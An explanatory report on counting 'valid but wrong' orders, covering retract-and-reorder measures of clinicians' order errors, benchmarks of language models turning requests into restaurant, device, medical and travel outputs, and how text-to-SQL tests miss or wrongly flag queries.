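Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning behind these queries in *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*. They assume that the cancelled order was an error and the order after it was the correction, so the change between the two shows the type of error. If the patient changed, it was a wrong-patient error. If the clinician ordered a different drug or test for the same patient, it was a wrong-order error. If only one detail such as the dose, route or frequency changed, it was a wrong-parameter error.

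A changed order was not always wrong to begin with. A clinician may change an order because a laboratory result has just arrived or because the pharmacy stocks a different tablet. Spector and colleagues also found doctors replacing one 40-milligram order with two 20-milligram orders, and rewrote the wrong-dose query to skip such cases. The size of a change can also help distinguish errors from other changes. They think a switch from 29 units of insulin to 30 may only reflect what is available, but a switch from 3 to 30 is probably the correction of an error.

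### What clinicians said on the phone

Researchers phone the clinicians to find out how often the inference is right. At Montefiore, Adelman and colleagues ran the query every 12 hours and reached clinicians within 12 hours of the event. Of 223 events, 170 were wrong-patient orders. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are real errors, was 76.2% (95% confidence interval 70.6% to 81.9%). Montefiore's logs for 2009 held 6,885 events among 9,024,723 orders. Multiplying the events by 0.762 gives the estimate of 5,246 errors, or 58 per 100,000 orders.

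Two other health systems got similar results, with 81 of 100 events confirmed at a veterans' system in New York and 188 of 245 at NewYork-Presbyterian. From the calls, Spector and colleagues attributed 80.6% of the wrong-patient errors to interruptions and only 10.6% to clinicians clicking the name next to the right one, which researchers had commonly suspected was the cause.

In *Develop and Validate Health IT Safety Measures to Capture Violations*, Adelman (2022) extended the method to other errors at NewYork-Presbyterian. Two clinicians classified each event from the interview notes, and a third settled disagreements.

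| What the query looked for | Minutes allowed to cancel / reorder | Events checked | Confirmed errors | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 10 / 10 | 245 | 188 | 76.7% |
| Wrong patient | 30 / 10 | 329 | 212 | 64.4% |
| Wrong dose (change of at least 10%) | 30 / 10 | 279 | 214 | 76.7% |
| Wrong frequency | 30 / 10 | 118 | 103 | 87.3% |
| Wrong route | 30 / 10 | 108 | 92 | 85.2% |
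| Any order cancelled by the clinician who placed it | 30 / no reorder needed | 344 | 260 | 75.6% |

Surprisingly, the last row shows that quick cancellations overall were errors about as often as cancellations followed by a new dose. So for doses, the second order adds little evidence that the first was a mistake, but it shows what kind of mistake to look for.

These percentages may be too high or too low. The interviewers worked on weekdays during business hours and spoke to whoever they could reach, so errors made on night shifts may differ from those they recorded. Some clinicians may not have wanted to admit a mistake, which would lower the figures. In the procedure Spector and colleagues describe, reviewers also count doubtful cases as false positives.

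### How long to wait

Montefiore's clinicians cancelled their wrong-patient orders after an average of 1 minute and 18 seconds, so Koppel's rule of ignoring cancellations in the first minute would have discarded many of them. A longer cancellation window catches few additional errors. When NewYork-Presbyterian extended its window from 10 to 30 minutes, interviewers checked 84 additional events and confirmed only 24 as errors.

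For wrong frequencies, Spector and colleagues found that a longer wait only slightly lowered the share of events that interviewers confirmed. With 5 minutes to cancel and 2 to reorder, interviewers had confirmed 72 of 80 events (90%), and a search of about 6.2 million orders found 5,643 events. With 30 and 10 minutes, they had confirmed 130 of 151 (86%), and the search found 13,186. The longer wait more than halved the number of orders a trial would need to test a remedy.

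Coincidence probably explains the difference. A doctor on a ward may order the same blood test for many patients in an hour, so a longer window catches more pairs of unrelated orders. Spector and colleagues describe a case in which a clinician cancels a duplicate order and then happens to order the same thing for someone else. A doctor is much less likely to cancel a drug and then, for unrelated reasons, order it for the same patient at a different frequency.

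### A year of cancelled orders

In 2018, clinicians at the large health system that Spector and colleagues studied placed 21,401,986 orders and retracted 385,965 of them (1.8%) within 30 minutes.

| What followed the cancellation | Orders | Share of cancelled orders |
|---|---|---|
| The same order with a detail changed (wrong parameter) | 112,114 | 29.0% |
| The same order for another patient (wrong patient) | 11,537 | 3.0% |
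| Anything else | 262,314 | 68.0% |

The last row combines wrong-order errors, errors that nobody replaced with a new order, and cancellations unrelated to an error, so there is no separate count of wrong drugs. The wrong-parameter counts are also slightly inconsistent, because those for medications and other orders add up to 4,031 fewer than the total of 112,114.

Only some of these events are errors. If 64.4% of the 11,537 wrong-patient events were errors, as in the interviews, there would be about 7,400 wrong-patient errors. If 75.6% of all the cancelled orders were errors, the total would be about 290,000, with more than half in the last row even if every event in the other two rows were an error. Both estimates are rough because they apply results from a few hundred interviews to a whole year of orders.

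Adelman's reviewers counted an order as an error if the clinician had placed it by accident or had placed it intentionally but it was clinically inappropriate. Of the confirmed wrong-patient errors, 97% were slips or lapses in carrying out a sound plan. Of the confirmed dose, frequency and route errors, between 62% and 69% were errors in the plan itself, such as a dose that ignored the patient's weight or test results. Those orders matched what the clinician intended, so they don't count as "valid but wrong" actions. If about a third of the confirmed dose errors were slips or lapses, only about a quarter of the events that the wrong-dose query flags are the kind of error this report covers.

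### Asking for the reason

Some hospitals have a more direct source because their software lets clinicians void an order, which marks it as a mistake, instead of discontinuing it. Researchers can then search for voided orders and the reasons given. *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* (Garrod, Fox and Rutter, 2023) reviewed 15 American papers on both approaches. In three studies of voiding, between 70% and 93% of the voided drug orders were real errors. The stated reasons were less accurate. They were right 70% and 80% of the time in two of the studies, and in the third, "wrong patient" was right only 48% of the time.

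Voiding can reveal errors that retract-and-reorder misses, because it doesn't require a second order and still works if someone other than the person who placed the order cancels it. In one of the studies, pharmacists voided nearly half of the erroneous orders. The time limit also matters less. In another study, the median time from order to void was about 23 minutes, well past the 10-minute window for wrong-patient events.

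Garrod and colleagues point out that voiding is a form of voluntary reporting, because a clinician who doesn't want to admit an error can discontinue the order instead. Many seem to do so. The studies found between 210 and 490 voided orders per 100,000. In the 2018 data, clinicians cancelled 259,171 of 5,462,029 medication orders within 30 minutes, or about 4,700 per 100,000. The hospitals and definitions differ, but even if only half of those cancellations were errors, the error rate would still be several times the rate of voided orders.

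Researchers can also learn little about what happened from the reason a prescriber gives for discontinuing an order. *Outpatient CPOE orders discontinued due to 'erroneous entry'* (Hickman and colleagues, 2018) found 57,972 drug orders that prescribers had discontinued as erroneous over nearly three years. The charts held so little information about the errors that the team began contacting prescribers soon after each new error.

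Garrod and colleagues recommended using retract-and-reorder to count wrong-patient errors and voiding to count other kinds, because the retract-and-reorder studies they found covered only wrong-patient errors. Their search ended in 2021, and Adelman's results for dose, route and frequency errors have since weakened the case for using separate methods.

### The errors nobody catches

Retract-and-reorder counts only the errors that someone noticed and the original clinician corrected. Suppose clinicians at a hospital place 1,000 wrong orders a year and catch 900. The query counts those 900, and the other 100 go through. If the hospital then trains its staff to reread their orders and they catch 980, the count rises by 9% while the number that go through falls by 80%. On NQF's scale, where a lower rate means better quality, the hospital would score worse after the training, and a hospital where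 nobody rereads orders could score very well.

Comparisons between hospitals have the same weakness. NQF lists raw rates for six health systems, ranging from 64 to 163 wrong-patient events per 100,000 orders. The highest rate comes from five emergency departments, a setting where other studies have also found high rates, but differences among the rest could reflect how many errors clinicians make or how many they catch. NQF's staff rated the measure's reliability as high. Part of the evidence was that the same query, run three times on the same 12,262,023 orders, found 7,128 events each time, but any fixed query should give the same result on fixed data. One member of NQF's review committee doubted the link to harm, since "by definition, these are the errors/events that are being caught and corrected".

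Kneifati-Hayek, Geist and colleagues (2023), in *Retrospective cohort study of wrong-patient imaging order errors*, estimated that about 2% of wrong-patient orders reach the patient. Among 293,039 orders for scans involving radiation, they found 148 retract-and-reorder events and 3 cases in which the wrong patient was exposed to radiation. But the 3 cases came from the hospital's mandatory reports to New York State, so the estimate includes only exposures that someone had noticed and reported. If 27 more had gone unnoticed, the share would be about 17%.

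Supporters of the method reply that near misses have the same causes as harmful errors, so a remedy that reduces one should reduce the other. NQF's document cites a study of hospital records that found similar causes behind 247 harmful drug events and 194 near misses. This reasonably supports using the count to compare two versions of the same screen, as long as the change does not also affect how often clinicians notice their mistakes. It gives weaker support for using the count to estimate the total number of errors, because errors with the same cause can differ in how easy they are to notice. According to Adelman, the ordering clinician caught 93% of the confirmed wrong-patient errors, whereas pharmacists and other staff caught a substantial share of the wrong doses. A wrong dose that looks plausible is less likely to be caught and therefore less likely to be counted.

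### A log for orders that an AI drafts

The queries that Spector and colleagues describe exclude system-generated orders, which a computer creates instead of a person. That makes sense for automatic orders, which have no clinician to interview. But if a hospital's software labels an AI assistant's orders as system-generated, the queries would exclude all of them too.

A different problem arises if the software attributes the orders to the doctor who signs them, because NQF's document defines the ordering clinician as the person who enters the order into the computer. When a physician gives an order aloud and a nurse enters it, the nurse is the ordering clinician, because the nurse could select the wrong patient. By the same logic, an AI assistant that fills in a doctor's order should count as the ordering clinician. A doctor who cancelled that order would be cancelling someone else's, and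 the query would ignore the cancellation, as it ignored Chen's. Spector and colleagues suggest that future measures could cover orders that an intern places and a supervisor cancels, and a query of that kind would suit AI drafts better.

Even so, it would miss corrections the doctor makes before signing. Suppose the doctor asks for 50 micrograms, the assistant drafts 100, and the doctor changes the number and signs. The hospital's records then contain one correct order and no cancellation. To count this error, the hospital would need to keep the doctor's request, the assistant's draft, any edits, the signed order and any later reversal. It could then calculate how often doctors edit drafts before signing and how often they reverse orders afterward.

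The stored request would also help explain the edits. If the request was for 50, the draft for 100 and the signed order for 50, the assistant made an error and the doctor fixed it. If the request and the draft both had 50 and the doctor signed for 75, the doctor probably changed plans. If the request had 50 while the draft and the signed order both had 100, the hospital could find a discrepancy that nobody had noticed, which retract-and-reorder cannot do. The comparison would still miss errors in anything the doctor left unsaid and errors that speech recognition introduced into the stored request.

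To count the wrong orders that only doctors can catch, a hospital would need to know how often doctors notice them. It could test this by planting known errors in draft orders. To use invented figures, if doctors corrected 40% of the planted errors, and in ordinary use corrected real errors in 2% of drafts, then about 5% of drafts would contain errors and 3% would get through with their errors uncorrected. For this estimate to work, the planted errors would have to be as hard to spot as the real ones.

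## How often do language models turn a request into the wrong order?

Hospital logs usually record only the order, not the request, so researchers use tests to count an AI assistant's mistranslations. They write the requests themselves, or have trained people work out the right order for each one, and then score a model's output against that answer.

### Three hundred restaurant orders

Li's ordering test, OrderBench, contains 300 customer requests to a restaurant with a seven-item menu, divided into ten categories of 30. The restaurant should accept the orders in six categories, which cover simple orders, quantities and sizes, removed ingredients, changes that apply to only some of the items, changes that several items share, and orders that are safe for a customer with an allergy. In the other four, the order should not go through as stated, because it conflicts with an allergy or a diet,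 names a dish that is not on the menu, or asks for a change the restaurant doesn't offer.

Li wrote request templates by hand and used a program to vary the wording, so every request has a known answer. The model has to return a status (accept, ask for clarification, or reject for safety), a list of items, and the allergies and dietary limits that the customer stated. The scoring gives no partial credit:

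$$\text{success}=\mathbb{1}[s=s^{*}]\cdot\mathbb{1}[I=I^{*}]\cdot\mathbb{1}[K=K^{*}]$$

Here *s* is the status, *I* is the list of items with their quantities, sizes and changes, *K* is the set of stated constraints, and the stars mark the hand-coded answer. Each bracket equals 1 if its two sides match and 0 if they don't. An output that leaves out a default size therefore fails, even though the kitchen might have made the right meal.

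Li also counted unsafe acceptances, in which the model accepts an order that should have been stopped. The term includes harmless cases, such as an order for pineapple on a burger, which the restaurant doesn't sell.

Four models with openly published weights answered every request twice, first with the schema included as text in the prompt, and then with the provider also enforcing it. The number in each model's name is its approximate size in billions of parameters.

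| Model | Schema enforced? | Output matches schema | Fully correct | Unsafe acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | No | 100% | 83.0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Yes | 100% | 81.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | No | 100% | 31.3% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | Yes | 100% | 30.7% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 68.7% | 31.7% | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 100% | 36.0% | 8.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | No | 91.7% | 0.0% | 45.0% |
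| Gemma 2 2B | Yes | 100% | 2.0% | 41.7% |

Enforcing the schema did little to improve correctness. The small drop for GPT-OSS and the rise for Llama could both be due to chance. Enforcement reduced unsafe acceptances for the two smallest models, by 5.0 points for Llama and 3.3 points for Gemma, and these reductions are probably not due to chance.

Gemma's results look like those of a program that accepts every request. Since 180 of the 300 requests should be accepted, such a program would return the right status 60% of the time and make unsafe acceptances at least 40% of the time. With the schema enforced, Gemma returned the right status 61.0% of the time and made unsafe acceptances 41.7% of the time. All its outputs matched the schema.

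Some of GPT-OSS's failures would have done no harm. Li's results by category imply that it failed 56 of the 300 requests with the schema enforced. In 21 of these, the order conflicted with an allergy or a diet. The model accepted none of those 21 orders, so its mistake was elsewhere in the output, such as in how it recorded the customer's constraints. The other 35 failures were among the 180 requests that the restaurant should have accepted. The model chose the wrong status at most four times in the whole test, so in at least 31 of the 35 it accepted the order but got something in it wrong. These 31 to 35 cases are 17% to 19% of the 180, the closest figure in the test to a rate of valid but wrong actions.

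Those 35 failures were unevenly spread:

| Kind of request (30 of each) | Failures by GPT-OSS, schema enforced |
|---|---|
| Removed ingredients | 11 |
| Changes to only some of the items | 9 |
| Orders that are safe for an allergy | 8 |
| Changes shared by several items | 5 |
| Simple orders | 2 |
| Quantities and sizes | 0 |

The model copied numbers and sizes correctly in all 30 requests that included them, though with so few requests its true error rate could still be close to 10%. It made more errors matching changes to the right items. If this holds for drug orders, a model may be more likely to attach a dose to the wrong drug than to miscopy a dose the doctor states plainly.

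### Two vegan bowls, only one with avocado

One of Li's examples shows how a model can get every word of a request into the order and still misplace one of them. A customer asks for "Two vegan bowls, only one with avocado." In simplified form, the right order has two lines:

`[{"item": "vegan bowl", "quantity": 1, "add": ["avocado"]}, {"item": "vegan bowl", "quantity": 1, "add": []}]`

With the schema enforced, Qwen3 produced one:

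`[{"item": "vegan bowl", "quantity": 2, "add": ["avocado"]}]`

The wrong order parses, and it has the required fields with values of the right type. The restaurant sells vegan bowls, offers avocado with them, and lets customers order two. The customer mentioned no allergy, and a check that counted the bowls would find the right number. The only fault is that both bowls have avocado, and many customers do order two bowls with avocado.

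The format of the order may contribute to the mistake. Each line has one list of additions, which applies to every item on that line. The customer used one phrase for both bowls, so the model has to split that phrase into two lines before it can record the difference between them. A model that works through the sentence from left to right can fill in "two", "vegan bowl" and "avocado" and then have no field for "only one". A schema that gave every bowl its own line would at least make the model decide on additions for each bowl separately, but Li did not test one.

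When the schema was enforced, requests of this kind had the lowest success rate of the ten categories, 19.2% across the four models. GPT-OSS got 70% right, Qwen3 7%, and Llama and Gemma none.

The mistake can also get past a check that would stop an unsafe acceptance. A program with a copy of the menu can reject pineapple on a burger, but it can't reject a second portion of avocado, because nothing on the menu rules that out. Allergy checks can also fail if the model leaves the allergy out of the order, as in the earlier cheese sauce example. In 4.7% of all outputs with the schema enforced, the model failed to preserve an allergen correctly.

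### Newer models and household devices

Li warns against reading OrderBench's rates as estimates for any real restaurant. The requests are synthetic, each conversation has a single turn, and a better prompt might raise the scores. The models were also well behind the best available when Li ran the test in May 2026.

*SmartIntent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer open models on 2,000 requests to control devices in a simulated home, written in Chinese, English and French. Each request came with a list of the devices, their current settings and the commands they supported. The model had to return a structured command, answer a question about a device, or ask for clarification.

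| Model | Correct format | Correct action and settings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | 99.6% | 87.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.9% | 86.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 99.2% | 79.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 99.4% | 77.4% |

The gap between the columns gives the minimum share of outputs that were well formed but wrong. Of Qwen3.6's outputs, 99.6% had the correct format and 87.0% had the correct action, so at least 12.6% had the correct format but the wrong action. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the minimum is 22.0%.

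Parts of the scoring were generous. A brightness setting counted as correct if it was within 5 points of the reference, and any readable output earned credit when the user had only asked a question. The action score also ignored unrequested commands, although a separate score for device choice would reflect some of them. But the test may have been too harsh on vague requests. To create these, a program first picked a device and a change, and then a language model wrote a loosely worded instruction to fit. Someone who says the bedroom is gloomy might be equally happy with a lamp or an open curtain, but the reference answer includes only one.

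Wu and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning modes, so the models answered without first working through the problem. A company might do the same for speed, but the models might score higher with reasoning on.

The study also shows that a validity rate can be misleading. Wu and colleagues trained a small model on 1,000 examples and ran it on a local cluster, where 98.0% of its outputs on a standard set of 50 requests passed every check of format, device, command and permitted range. On the 2,000-request test, the same model chose the correct action 85.1% of the time. The figures are not directly comparable because the requests differ, but a building manager who saw only the first would have a poor idea of how often the model chose the wrong action. Most of the trained model's remaining errors were in requests that it should have carried out, and it almost always took no action when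 a device didn't exist.

Some tests of commercial models don't measure whether the output has the right meaning. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) collected 3,997 outputs from nine OpenAI and Anthropic models that were given the schema only in the prompt. Of these, 1,126 failed validation, but Verma did not assess whether the content of any output was right. One failure was arguably a better translation than an output that would have passed. The schema required identifiers to begin with a letter, and a GPT-5.6 model, asked to identify an entity named after a street address, returned `888_7th_avenue`. `building_888_7th_avenue` would have passed, but the task did not say how to adapt such a name, so the model would have had to guess.

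### Orders spoken during a consultation

Doctors mention orders while talking to a patient and sometimes revise them a minute later. *Overview of the MEDIQA-OE 2025 Shared Task on Medical Order Extraction* (Corbeil, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to turn such conversations into orders for drugs, laboratory tests, scans and follow-up visits. For each order, a system had to give a description, the type, the reason if there was one, and the transcript lines it came from.

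The test set had 100 conversations. The overview gives 255 orders for it, but this figure probably belongs to a different set. *Empowering Healthcare Practitioners with Language Models* (Corbeil, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) reports 255 orders for an earlier test set and says that the competition used an additional test set. The counts in *MasonNLP at MEDIQA-OE 2025* (Karim and Uzuner, 2025) also give 255 orders for the competition's development set, which teams could use to tune their systems.

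In the overview's example, a doctor tells a patient with heart failure, "i want to put you on some lasix, 40 milligrams a day." Lasix is a brand of furosemide, which helps the body get rid of excess fluid. The doctor then orders a blood test for diabetes and says to continue with omeprazole for reflux. The reference answer contains the Lasix and the blood test but not the omeprazole, because the patient already takes it and the doctor did not explicitly renew it. A system that turned every drug mentioned into an order would create a duplicate order for omeprazole. Duplicate orders were the most common kind of technology-related error in the recent study of two children's hospitals.

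The organizers first paired each of a system's orders with the reference order whose description shared the most words with it. They then calculated a match score, which combines the share of the system's orders that had a match and the share of reference orders that the system found. The winning system used GPT-4 with constrained decoding and scored 81.8. Corbeil and colleagues treat the remaining 18 points as omitted or invented orders. The match score doesn't measure the content of the pairs, so a second score measured how well the descriptions agreed, and the winning system scored 66.8.

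The second score sounds closer to a measure of meaning, but it only counts shared words. If the system's description has *m* words, the reference has *n*, and they have *c* in common, the score for a pair is

$$F_1=\frac{2c}{m+n}$$

The reference "lasix 40 milligrams a day" has five words. Here is how some possible outputs would score against it.

| System's description | Shared words | Score | Is it the order the doctor gave? |
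|---|---|---|---|
| lasix 40 milligrams a day | 5 | 1.00 | Yes |
| lasix 400 milligrams a day | 4 | 0.80 | No, the dose is ten times too high |
| lasix 40 milligrams | 3 | 0.75 | Only in part, as the frequency is missing |
| furosemide 40 mg daily | 1 | 0.22 | Yes |

A tenfold overdose scores higher than an incomplete order, and a correct order in a pharmacist's usual wording scores lowest. The overdose would not affect the match score, because the description would still pair with the right reference. Tuning a system to this score would teach it to repeat the doctor's phrasing, which often preserves the meaning but does not specifically prevent errors in the number.

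An overdose would also barely stand out in the results. The description score can be at most the match score, so dividing the description score (66.8) by the match score (81.8) gives a rough average of 0.82 for the pairs that matched. An order for 400 milligrams would score 0.80, about the same as a typical matched order.

A better test would split each description into a drug, a dose, a unit and a frequency, and compare each part separately, as OrderBench does with food. It would also need a list of equivalent drug names, so that Lasix and furosemide counted as the same drug.

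The errors people found by reading the outputs are more informative than the scores. Karim and Uzuner, whose system came fifth, describe a doctor who wanted a white blood cell count in two to three weeks. In one output, the system ordered "complete blood work" without a date. In another, it applied "two to three weeks" to a follow-up visit. For a different patient, who needed only drugs, it invented an email follow-up in one month. In earlier experiments with this kind of data, Corbeil and colleagues noticed that models sometimes merged several laboratory tests into one order when the doctor had listed them together. All of these errors could fit the required format.

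These results don't give an error rate for current medical products. The conversations were simulated, and the best systems used GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are no longer the best models available. The reference answers are also not perfectly reliable. Agreement between the trained annotators was 0.768, so some of the models' apparent mistakes may be cases where two people would also have disagreed.

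### Wrong judgment and wrong translation

A model can choose a bad treatment, or it can choose a good one and enter the wrong order. The two errors can look alike in a patient's record, but a hospital would fix them differently. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to tell them apart. Its 100 tasks were adapted from real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. An agent had to search a patient's record, decide what to do, place the orders and write a note, which took an average of 27 tool calls. Tasks in an earlier test, MedAgentBench, were mostly single steps such as placing one order.

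Liu and colleagues divided the tasks into 670 checkpoints. To check an order, a program searched the record afterward for an entry with the right drug, dose range and frequency. To check a clinical judgment, a language model usually compared the agent's reasoning with a list of points that physicians had reviewed.

GPT-5.5, the best of the 12 models, completed 46% of the tasks on an average attempt. It completed only 28% of them in all three attempts, so it often succeeded on one attempt and failed on another with the same request. Most of the models did much worse.

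| Type of checkpoint | Share of failed checkpoints, average of 12 models |
|---|---|
| Clinical reasoning | 50.4% |
| Action execution (placing the right orders) | 18.8% |
| Documentation | 18.4% |
| Data retrieval | 12.4% |

The percentages in the table are shares of the failures, so 18.8% is not the share of all orders that models got wrong. Not every failure to place the right order is a translation error, because an agent that has settled on the wrong drug will usually order that drug.

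When Liu and colleagues looked more closely at GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, they found that failures to place orders were mainly what they call an "output gap", in which the agent wrote the right action in its note but never created the order. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed a 69-year-old woman whose adrenal glands made too little cortisol because of a problem with the signals that control them. The agent concluded that the glands themselves had failed and recommended fludrocortisone, a drug she did not need and that could have raised her blood pressure. This was an error of judgment, because an order for fludrocortisone would have matched the agent's plan exactly.

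The same plan called for an urgent referral to a cardiologist, but the agent never placed it. The agent may have judged the case correctly and failed only to turn its plan into an order. Checking individual orders could not have caught this, because there was no order to check. A program could have caught it by comparing the agent's note with the list of orders. That comparison would not have caught the fludrocortisone error, because the note itself was wrong.

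Better models seem to place orders more reliably, at about the same pace as they improve at everything else. Action failures made up between 14% and 21% of the failed checkpoints for every model, so a model that fails far fewer checkpoints also has fewer action failures. For example, if one model fails 300 checkpoints and another fails 100 (invented figures), and a fifth of the failures involve orders in both cases, the first has 60 such failures and the second has 20. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, GPT-5.5 had fewer failures than Claude Opus 4.6 in every subgroup. The figures therefore do not support their conclusion that turning clinical decisions into orders is a problem "largely independent of model capability".

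### Errors in what the user sees

A model can also corrupt information on its way back to the user. In *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents*, Hoang measured this in 2026 using a travel agent already in service. The model received a list of flights from a search tool and had to present it to the customer. Hoang ran 50 searches with each of four ways of delivering the results and compared the output with the original data.

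In the three formats that passed through the model, 11% to 13% of values were wrong or missing. The errors included wrong times, shortened names and dropped rows, and nothing warned the customer. Enforcing a schema did not clearly change the overall error rate. Some of the errors were trivial, such as an abbreviated airline name. The formats differed most on the longest lists, so the average does not describe a typical search. In the fourth arrangement, the software sent the tool's data straight to the customer's screen alongside the model's text. This removed the errors by design, because the model never rewrote the data.

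Hoang's test included no bookings and did not give the model the customer's request, so the figures do not measure how often the agent misunderstood people. An error in a list can still lead to a valid but wrong action later. If the screen shows an evening flight as leaving at 8:15 in the morning and the customer picks it, the agent will book exactly the flight the customer selected, even though the customer meant to leave in the morning. Something similar happened to the trainee doctors who mistook a pharmacy's stock size for the usual dose.

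### Order drafting in hospitals

Hospitals in the United States can already buy software that drafts orders from conversation. Oracle (2026) announced in February that its Clinical AI Agent, which listens to appointments and writes notes, could also draft orders for laboratory tests, scans, new and refilled prescriptions, and follow-up visits. A physician reviews and approves each draft. The feature had not reached every customer by April, when Oracle reported that Southwest General, a hospital group already using the note-writing software, planned to add automated order creation as it became available.

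Besides transcribing, the software uses the patient's earlier orders, the physician's list of favorite orders and the organization's preferences to "complete contextually appropriate orders", according to Oracle. Oracle does not specify in its announcement which fields the software fills in this way. HIT Consultant (2026) reports that when a doctor mentions amoxicillin, the software infers the likely dose, frequency and pharmacy. HLTH's *Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent Adds Automated Order Creation Features* (2026) makes the same claim a day later, but it summarizes another news story, so it may not be independent confirmation.

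If the trade reports are right, the software faces a harder problem than the systems in the MEDIQA-OE competition, which only had to find what the doctor had said. Suppose a doctor has ordered levothyroxine 30 times at 100 micrograms and 10 times at 50, then tells a patient, "I'll start you on levothyroxine," without mentioning a dose. Software that fills in the doctor's most frequent choice will be right three times out of four, but every error will affect a patient who needs the lower dose, such as an older patient with heart disease. Comparing the draft order with the transcript will not reveal the error, because the transcript contains no dose.

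Oracle calls the drafts "highly accurate", but its announcement doesn't include an error rate or how often physicians change a draft before approving it. A hospital could work out the second figure by keeping each draft and comparing it with the signed order. If the software marked which values the doctor spoke and which it supplied, the hospital could also check whether doctors correct the supplied values more often.

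## How do you test whether a database query means what was asked?

Hospitals, shops and banks keep most of their records in databases queried in a language called SQL. A text-to-SQL system translates a question in ordinary language into a SQL query. This task is the most studied form of semantic parsing, and researchers have tried several ways to test whether a query that runs also answers the question.

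The usual test pairs each question with a database and a reference query written by a person, called the gold query. A program then compares the system's query with the gold query. A false positive is a wrong query that the test counts as correct, and a false negative is a correct query that it counts as wrong.

### Comparing the text

Suppose a doctor asks for all patients over 65 who take warfarin or aspirin, two drugs that raise the risk of bleeding. The reference query selects names from a table of patients under this condition:

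`age > 65 AND (drug = 'warfarin' OR drug = 'aspirin')`

One system writes a condition that means the same thing:

`drug IN ('warfarin', 'aspirin') AND age > 65`

Another leaves out the brackets:

`drug = 'warfarin' OR drug = 'aspirin' AND age > 65`

SQL applies AND before OR, much as arithmetic does multiplication before addition. Without brackets around the two drug conditions, the age limit applies only to aspirin patients, and the query returns warfarin patients of every age.

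The simplest measure, exact match, accepts a query only if its text is identical to the reference. It rejects both systems' queries, which is correct for the one with missing brackets but wrong for the other. Its typical error is a false negative, because the same request can usually be written in several ways in SQL. It produces no false positives as long as the reference is right.

Spider, a widely used set of questions published in 2018, came with a more lenient test that compares queries clause by clause and ignores the order of the clauses. *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites* (Zhong, Yu and Klein, 2020) applied this test to the output of 21 systems. It wrongly rejected 2.6% of queries on average, and 8.1% for the worst-affected system. In one case, the reference query sorted a list of dates from latest to earliest and took the first, while the system's query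 selected the latest date directly.

Spider's measure also accepted some wrong queries. It did not compare constants, so it would have treated "over 65" and "over 56" as the same condition. This would make it unsuitable for checking drug orders, where a wrong number may be the only mistake.

### Comparing the answers

Most researchers now run both queries and compare what comes back. Execution accuracy is the share of generated queries that return the same result as the reference on a given database. Under this measure, the rewritten query with the list of drugs passes, as it should. But suppose the test database contains these five patients:

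| Patient | Age | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| Alvarez | 72 | warfarin |
| Brandt | 81 | aspirin |
| Chowdhury | 70 | metformin |
| Dunn | 58 | aspirin |
| Eriksen | 49 | metformin |

The reference query returns Alvarez and Brandt. The query without brackets returns the same two names, because the only warfarin patient happens to be over 65, so it counts as correct. If the hospital adds a sixth patient, Farouk, who is 54 and takes warfarin, the reference query still returns two names but the query without brackets returns three.

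Whether a test table exposes a mistake depends on small details of the data. If the system had left out the brackets but put the age condition first, as in `age > 65 AND drug = 'warfarin' OR drug = 'aspirin'`, the query would have returned Dunn, and the five-row table would have exposed the mistake.

False positives like this are the typical error of execution accuracy. Zhong and colleagues found that using Spider's original databases inflated scores by 6.5 points on average, and by 11.0 points on the hardest questions. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) notes that the problem is worse when the test data is sparse, because many different queries then return nothing. If the clinic had no patients over 65, a query for elderly warfarin patients would return the same empty result as a query for elderly penicillin patients. *Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their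 Limitations* (2025) recommends trying other databases, especially when the result is empty.

Execution accuracy also has false negatives. A system that returns each patient's age beside the name fails, although the doctor might be glad to have the age. *SQLMorph* (2026) proposes partial credit, based on the share of returned cells that are correct and the share of correct cells that the query returned. On the six-patient table, the query without brackets would score 67% on the first measure and 100% on the second. Partial credit shows what kind of mistake the system made, but it can't detect a wrong query that returns the right cells by coincidence, as the same query would on the five-patient table, where it would score 100% on both measures.

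### Testing on many databases

The sixth patient exposed the missing brackets, so an obvious remedy is to test on more data. Zhong and colleagues worked out how to choose that data without knowing in advance which mistakes a system will make:

1. They edit the reference in one place at a time to produce "neighbor" queries. In the example, neighbors might use `age >= 65` or `age > 66`, or drop the age condition.
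2. They generate random databases with the right tables and columns, mixing in values from the reference and close variants of them.
3. They keep a database only if it separates the reference from a neighbor that none of the databases kept so far can separate.
4. They run the system's query and the reference on every database they kept, and accept the query only if the results always agree.

The five-row table can't distinguish `age > 65` from `age >= 65`, because nobody in it is exactly 65. A good test suite would include a 65-year-old who takes one of the drugs. None of the edits removes a pair of brackets, but the random databases combine ages and drugs freely, so one of them would very probably contain a young patient on warfarin, which would expose missing brackets.

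For Spider, the method produced an average of 94 neighbors per question. Zhong and colleagues generated 1,000 random databases for each set of tables and kept about 42 for each question. On the original databases, 5% of the neighbors returned the same results as the reference query, compared with less than 1% on the new ones. Running the reference queries on one processor took 75 minutes with the new databases, up from about one minute with the originals.

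Some false positives remain. A query for dogs younger than average and a query for dogs no older than average return different results only if some dog is exactly the average age, which random data rarely produces. Test suites can also cause false negatives by including databases that could not exist. In a table of basketball results, "team A won" and "team A scored more points" should always agree, but a random generator may create a game in which the losing team scored more.

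Zhong and colleagues checked the method by reading 100 queries that the test suites had accepted but Spider's own measure had rejected, and found that all 100 were correct. But they warned that developers who tune their systems to the new measure might eventually find its gaps.

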